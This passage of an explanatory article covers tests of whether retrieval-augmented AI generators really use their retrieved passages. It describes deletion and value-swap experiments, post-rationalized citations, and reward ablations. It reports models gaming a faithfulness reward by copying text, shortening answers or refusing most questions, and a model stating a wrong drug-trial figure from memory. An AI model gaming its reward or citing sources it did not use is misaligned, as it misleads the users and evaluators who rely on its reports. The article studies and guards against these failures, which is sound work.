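| Correct | Correct | The generator remembers or guesses the answer, or the remaining text still supports it |
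| Abstains | Abstains | The generator reacts to any cut, or the control text mattered after all |
| Varies between runs | Correct | The generator guesses some of the time, which a single run could miss |

### An example with 80 questions

Suppose a generator answers 80 questions correctly with the intact context. Without the evidence, it abstains on 50, gives 18 correct answers from memory and gets 12 wrong. The two kinds of soundness are then:

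Soundness = (50 + 18)/80 = 85%

Strict soundness = 50/80 = 62.5%

Suppose also that the generator answers 76 of the 80 correctly when it sees only the text Merlin keeps, so completeness is 95%. The information formula gives about 0.31 bits with ordinary soundness and 0.08 bits with strict soundness, and the whole difference is due to the 18 answers from memory.

Neither figure is a guarantee here. The formula assumes, among other things, an adversary that looks for the most misleading selection, whereas this test removes the evidence and leaves everything else. Morgana might have produced more than 12 wrong answers. The sample is also small. With 80 questions, the 95% confidence interval for strict soundness is about 52% to 72%, which corresponds to 0.04 to 0.15 bits.

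In a real test, testers don't know in advance that the 18 correct answers came from memory. A simple check is to ask the same questions with no context. If the generator still answers correctly, it probably didn't get the answers from the incomplete context, but if it fails, the remaining text probably contained a clue.

Yes-or-no questions need more care because they are easy to guess correctly. The generator gave 30 answers without the evidence, and coin tosses would get at least 18 of 30 right about 18% of the time. So 18 correct answers would be weak evidence of memory for yes-or-no questions like the contract one, but strong evidence for questions such as who wrote a particular novel.

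### A deletion study with a control

In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran all three conditions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used questions from HybridQA, which require both a table and a Wikipedia passage linked from it. In the control condition, they removed a passage that did not contain the reference answer, choosing the one closest in length to the linked passage. They ran every case three times in each condition.

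| Context | Cases | Correct in at least two of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64 | 63 |
| Linked passage removed | 64 | 9 |
| Similar-length passage removed | 59 | 57 |

Removing the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 78 percentage points, averaged over the runs. Removing the other passage caused no measurable loss, so the shorter context does not explain the drop. Answers also became less stable without the linked passage. The model gave the same answer in all three runs in 43 of 64 cases, compared with 54 of 59 in the control condition.

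The 78-point drop is weak evidence of how often a model relies on its passages in general, because the team chose 64 cases in which earlier outputs had been correct with the passage and incorrect without it. The new runs therefore show that the effect repeats in cases where it had already appeared. In a broader comparison of 200 to 903 pairs of contexts, accuracy was 29 to 31 points higher when the context included the linked passage, but the paired contexts also differed in other ways.

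Exact match also gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score of zero. The result shows that the answers depended on the passage, but not whether the model would have abstained without it. A test of Merlin-Arthur training should count abstentions and wrong answers separately.

### Knowing an answer and using it

A generator that answers correctly without the evidence doesn't need the passage, but it may still use the passage when it's there. To find out whether the generator relies on the passage or on what it learned in training when the two conflict, a tester can change the evidence instead of deleting it, for example by turning a ten-day deadline into a 20-day one, and check whether the answer changes to match.

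In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this test to six models with up to 14 billion parameters. They replaced a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory. The share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

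Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers with no context, and in 191 of those cases (87%) it still followed the altered passage. If the generator in the 80-question example behaved the same way, it would have followed the passage, when present, on about 16 of the 18 answers it remembered. Strict soundness is therefore a good measure of what the generator does when evidence is missing, but it can underestimate how much the generator relies on evidence it has.

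Larger changes to a passage can make a model more likely to answer from memory. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 8.5% of cases when the year in the passage was changed by two to five years, and in 17.6% when it was changed by 120 to 200 years. A model may use a passage and still reject an absurd date, so the altered value should be plausible.

Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this mistake roughly halved the measured rates. A deletion test that leaves the answer in a title would have the same flaw.

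Automatic scoring can also miss useful behaviour. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, the value learned in training and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The scoring program discarded these answers because they contained both values. Such answers are good for a reader, so a person should read a sample of the answers the program cannot classify.

### Why a genuine citation is not enough

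Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory and then finds a matching passage to cite, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization.

In one test of the 104-billion-parameter model Command R+, researchers added a few words from one of its cited statements to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and in 12% of cases when it was a random document.

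These rates lack a control for how often the model would cite each passage without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured this when they repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

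On two sets of Wikipedia questions, about one citation in seven moved to a previously uncited passage. On a third set it was one in eleven, and on web passages it was 3%. Without the added words, the model never cited these passages. The control without added words was essential for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. Under a loose scoring rule that counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79% to 90% of those passages after the words were added, but it had cited all of them before.

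Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the second passage, since after the change it does contain the words of the claim. The test shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by their wording, but not that its answers came from memory.

Changing a value in a passage gives more direct evidence of reliance than checking for citations. In the four largest models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages, so readers can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation.

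The team also found that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. Their explanation, that models choose citations that agree with their answers, does not fit this test, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered value. The checker did not detect that the numbers were different, which a search for the number would have caught. The problem is harder with unaltered passages, because a remembered answer can agree with its citation, and then checking for support cannot show where the answer came from.

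### Rewarding support for each claim

Checking citations during training can still improve them. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical model that searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then writes an answer with cited claims. With the full reward, a correct answer earns credit only if a separate checking model rates every claim as supported by a source it cites. A further reward increases with the strength of that support.

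The table shows the results of removing parts of the reward. A claim counts as fabricated here if it has no citation or its cited sources don't support it, even if it is true.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| The same, without the condition on accuracy credit | 75.0% | 12.8% |
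| The same, without any faithfulness reward | 74.8% | 28.5% |

Removing all the faithfulness rewards multiplied fabrication by six but lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the increase in fabrication.

In one example, a model trained without faithfulness rewards recommended a suitable pair of drugs for a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. But it wrote from memory that one of the drugs reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor reading the explanation would have overestimated the benefit.

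Chen and colleagues note that a passage can support a claim without having influenced the answer. To test influence, they replaced all the retrieved text with text retrieved for other questions. The model trained with the full reward and the model trained only on correct answers both started at about 75% accuracy, and they fell to 58.5% and 69.4% respectively. The size of each drop is uncertain because the replacement test used 800 questions, while the starting figures match averages over much larger question sets. The 11-point gap between the models on the same altered contexts is better evidence that the full reward made answers depend more on the retrieved text.

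Other search models trained mainly to give correct answers show a similar weakness. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether such systems properly used the text they had just retrieved in their reasoning. Search-R1 scored only 56% on HotpotQA.

### Longer answers and copied sentences

Exact match works for a date or a name but not for an answer of several paragraphs. The usual alternative is to split the answer into sentences and count how many the passages support. A generator can raise this score by copying, because a passage almost certainly supports a sentence taken from it.

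Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the problem as

R = a + ρ(c − a)

Suppose that 98% of the sentences a model copies from its passages have support, as do 90% of the sentences it writes itself. If the model copies a fifth of its sentences, its faithfulness score, the share of all its sentences that have support, is 91.6%. If it copies four fifths, the score is 96.4%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

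Models learn to exploit this during training. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B using GRPO with this score as the reward, and the results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for longer answers, changed as follows.

| Training | Faithfulness score | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Reference answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 6% | 45% |
| Faithfulness reward | 99% | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
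| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

The faithfulness reward produced a nearly perfect score but much worse answers. Adding a penalty for copying made the model copy less, but it then refused to answer most questions and filled the answers it did give with sentences that needed no evidence.

Their remedy gives credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

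- Less than half of it consists of runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The question alone is not enough to support it.
- The passages support it, with more credit when the checker is more certain.

An answer to the contract question might have three sentences. The first scores 0 because it repeats the ten-day clause word for word. The second also scores 0 because it says that the buyer gave notice after 15 working days, which the question already states. The third says that the notice came five working days too late. If the checker gives this sentence a 0.90 probability of being supported, it scores 1 − ln 0.90/ln 0.50, or 0.85.

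Ordinary GRPO would give all three sentences the same advantage, based on the whole answer's score. The new method compares each sentence's credit with those of all the sentences in the sampled answers. If these three sentences were the whole group, their advantages would be −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so training would encourage only the sentence that draws a conclusion from the evidence.

The team tested four models on five question sets. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. People who checked answers from Llama-3.1-8B found that 25% of its sentences lacked support after the training, compared with 33% before. These improvements did not come from copying more or writing less.

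The method rewards supported sentences but not abstention, and the average refusal rate of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. A developer of the kind of system discussed here would need to add a reward for abstaining on incomplete contexts, such as Morgana versions.

Copying is also not always a fault, since a lawyer would want to see the exact wording of the ten-day clause. For contracts, it makes sense to allow quotations but score them separately from the generator's explanations of them.

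A tester can apply the deletion test to a long answer one claim at a time. Removing the evidence for one claim should make the model drop that claim, or say that the documents don't settle the point, while the other claims stay the same. An answer with ten claims needs ten deletions and ten controls. Running each three times, plus three runs with the intact context, makes 63 runs, so checking a random sample of claims would be more practical.

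### Failures and the tests that expose them

| Failure | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Often none, because the answer is correct | Change the value in the passage and see whether the answer changes |
| Guessing when evidence is missing | A confident answer from an incomplete file | Remove the evidence and count abstentions and wrong answers separately |
| Reacting to any missing text | Abstention when the evidence is still present | Remove an equal amount of irrelevant text |
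| Adding a citation afterwards | Often none, because the passage supports the claim | Change the value in every passage and see whether the cited claim changes |
| Copying to raise the score | Long verbatim passages and little explanation | Score copied and self-written sentences separately |
| Writing empty sentences | Sentences that repeat the question | Check whether the question alone supports each sentence |
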